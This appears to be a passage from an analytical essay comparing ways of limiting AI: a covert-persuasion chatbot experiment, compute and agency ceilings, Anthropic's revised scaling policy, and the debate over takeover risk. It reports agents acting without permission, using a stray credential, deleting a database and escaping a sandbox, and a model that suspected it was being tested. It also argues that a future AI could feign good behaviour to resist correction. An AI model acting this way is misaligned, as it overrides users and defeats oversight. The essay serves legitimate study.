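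Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they do. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

1. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
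2. The control group used the chatbot without that instruction.
3. The last group also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this was equivalent to a 1-percentage-point change in support from the covert argument and a 21-point change from the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

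The subject rarely came up, which is part of the explanation. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to every group's version of the site, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

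The effect was small even among people who did get the message, so rarity does not fully explain the result. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.068 standard deviations for people who heard the covert argument because of their group assignment. They also used earlier conversations to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third in that ranking had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark may be much weaker than a sustained argument. The median covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one.

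The instructions effectively set a rate limit by allowing at most one mention per relevant conversation. A company could remove this limit, but more persuasion would be easier to notice. Even with the limit, users in the covert group were more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment covered one issue that most Americans have not thought much about, and Velez and colleagues expect weaker effects on more divisive ones. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive and use it for years. If a shift of one percentage point held across 10 million voters, it would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. A cap on the number of messages per user would not reduce that total.

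A limit on covert persuasion would also be awkward to enforce, since the company that runs the chatbot would be the suspect. Velez and colleagues suggest outside audits instead. Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden political slant in its answers. Such an audit detects persuasion after it has begun, so it can shorten a campaign but not cap its effect.

### Ceilings on computing power and agency

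AI that speeds up AI research raises a different problem, because each improvement can help produce the next. Anthropic's current safety policy sets a threshold at a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. A limit on the finished model's spending or users would not restrict that research, because it happens inside the company developing the model.

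Some proposals therefore put the limit on training. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, cite plans for a treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Computing power is attractive as a metered quantity because the largest training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. The time a developer needs to reach a ceiling is

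time = ceiling / (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data center with 10,000 chips would reach a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, while someone with eight chips would need about 99 years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large data centers and leave small users alone.

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after five years the same ceiling permits a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing at the start. A developer can also get more ability under the same ceiling by using distillation, or by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. A useful ceiling would have to fall over time, and regulators would have to work out how fast.

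Boddy and Joseph propose a ceiling on agency instead. An agent has more agency, in their account, if it holds to the same preferences across tasks, proceeds without asking people, and keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. They consider these properties separate from intelligence. PocketOS's agent, for example, went ahead without asking, and the accounting agent persisted with a record it could not repair.

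To measure these properties, they would train probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly a property is present. A developer would set a target between −1 and 1 for each property. While the model runs, software would compare the probe's reading with the target and adjust the internal activity *h*:

*h* → *h* + *αv*,

where *v* is the direction associated with the property and *α* is the size of the correction. Regulators could then set lower targets for an agent in a power station than for a research assistant, and prohibit any system above a maximum.

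Boddy and Joseph have not tested the idea on agents, and acknowledge that it needs testing. A probe could give a low reading for persistence while a model is behaving persistently, if the situation is unlike the probe's training examples. Companies would be reluctant to reduce persistence, since it is much of what customers pay for. It was among the traits that made GPT-6.1 Astra both more useful and harder to keep within its instructions. Anyone who runs an open-weight model could also remove the adjustment.

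### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required. Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The policy resembled a circuit breaker, but people at the company decided whether the threshold had been crossed and whether to stop.

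Version 3.0, published on February 24, removed the commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. One company alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND calls the highest level of security against theft by hostile states "currently not possible".

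Biological risk is one example of a harm that is hard to measure. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Trading halts avoid this problem because everyone can see whether an index has fallen 7%.

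In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. It moved stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public assessment of its models' risks every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself. It had revised the policy three more times by late May.

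The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some said no AI company's safety commitments deserved trust any longer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If the company reports that the risk is too high but carries on, the report will draw much less attention to the danger than a real pause would have.

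Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same level without similar ones. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force an expensive stop. They prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. But they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and that its argument about competition also supports pushing harder for regulation.

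Both defenders and critics can cite the other cases. Nothing enforced Knight Capital's position limit, so removing it from the rulebook would have changed nothing that day. But Citigroup's competitors had to follow the same market rules, so a broker that blocked dangerous orders did not lose customers to one that was free to send them.

### Resilience, prohibition and legal ceilings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), are the best-known defenders of ordinary safeguards. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and this would leave time to learn from accidents. They favor resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. They see the control of AI agents as an extension of existing safety engineering,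 with monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions. They also want most defenses against misuse to sit outside the model, such as DNA screening, which works whichever model the attacker used.

Much of the history of engineered limits fits their account. Stock exchanges, CrowdStrike and PocketOS's hosting company all improved their limits after a failure. The persuasion experiment also fits, because an ability that looked alarming in a survey had little effect in ordinary use.

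The best reply is that attackers adopt technology faster than hospitals or banks do. The SQLSlammer worm spread within half an hour without needing any institution's approval. An AI model that can break into a company network cheaply is useful to a criminal the day it becomes available. Learning from accidents also requires someone to be harmed first. Despite an earlier warning, Railway changed its rule on deletions only after PocketOS had lost its database.

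Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this way of learning would fail completely with an AI system much more capable than people. They think current training methods would give such a system goals its developers did not intend. The system would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction, so nobody could fix the mistake after the first serious failure. It would also try to get around any limit, and a more capable system would find ways to do so that the limit's designers had not thought of.

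A calculation shows why they give so little weight to limits that usually work. Suppose a limit holds 99.9% of the time and a system tests it 1,000 times, with independent results. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That limit is very good if each failure costs $10,000, but close to useless if one failure is enough for the system to escape human control for good.

Some current models' behavior supports Yudkowsky and Soares's concern about unexpected routes. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, and Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted computer when a tester told it to. But people noticed and corrected these failures, which is how trial and error should work. Critics can also reply that intelligence alone does not give a system money, computers or access to a laboratory. People control those things and can limit how much any system gets.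 Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently capable system could persuade or deceive those people, or break into their computers.

They also propose a limit, but on building such systems at all. They want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI and put powerful chips under supervision. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than a set number of chips without monitoring, with the threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

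Boddy and Joseph would let AI development continue up to a fixed level of agency. Supporters of legal ceilings agree with Anthropic that a company cannot easily stop alone, and conclude that the law should make everyone stop at the same point. The Market Access Rule did this for US brokers on a smaller scale.

A legal ceiling would still require a reliable way to measure whether a model exceeds it and a way to enforce it in every country with enough chips to exceed it. Governments would face the same difficulty Anthropic had in telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, with much more money at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that restricting who can build advanced AI concentrates power in a few organizations and leaves the world poorly prepared if the restriction fails. Supporters of a ceiling can answer that a country can both restrict development and prepare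 for failure, just as a bank can have both a payment cap and insurance.

### Disagreements about fact

Much of this dispute is about what AI systems will be able to do and how quickly, rather than about what people value. One disagreement is over how much warning there will be. If dangerous abilities grow gradually, weaker systems will cause smaller accidents first, and engineers can use those accidents to set limits. The UK government's network test is evidence against gradual growth, at least in hacking, because OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to succeeding in every completed run. But a pass-or-fail test can exaggerate a jump, because a model that completes 90% of the steps scores the same as one that completes none.

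The sides also differ on how easily an AI's ability turns into power over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, physical processes and other people's defenses greatly slow this down. Velez and colleagues' experiment is evidence that this happens in politics, but their chatbot followed a restrained instruction and had no plan of its own, so the experiment cannot show what a system would achieve if it chose its own targets and methods.

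Finally, they disagree about whether tests on current models will remain informative. Mythos Preview sometimes suspected it was being tested. If this makes models behave better, developers will see fewer small failures in tests than would occur in real use. Yudkowsky and Soares could then be right about the lack of warning even if abilities grow slowly.
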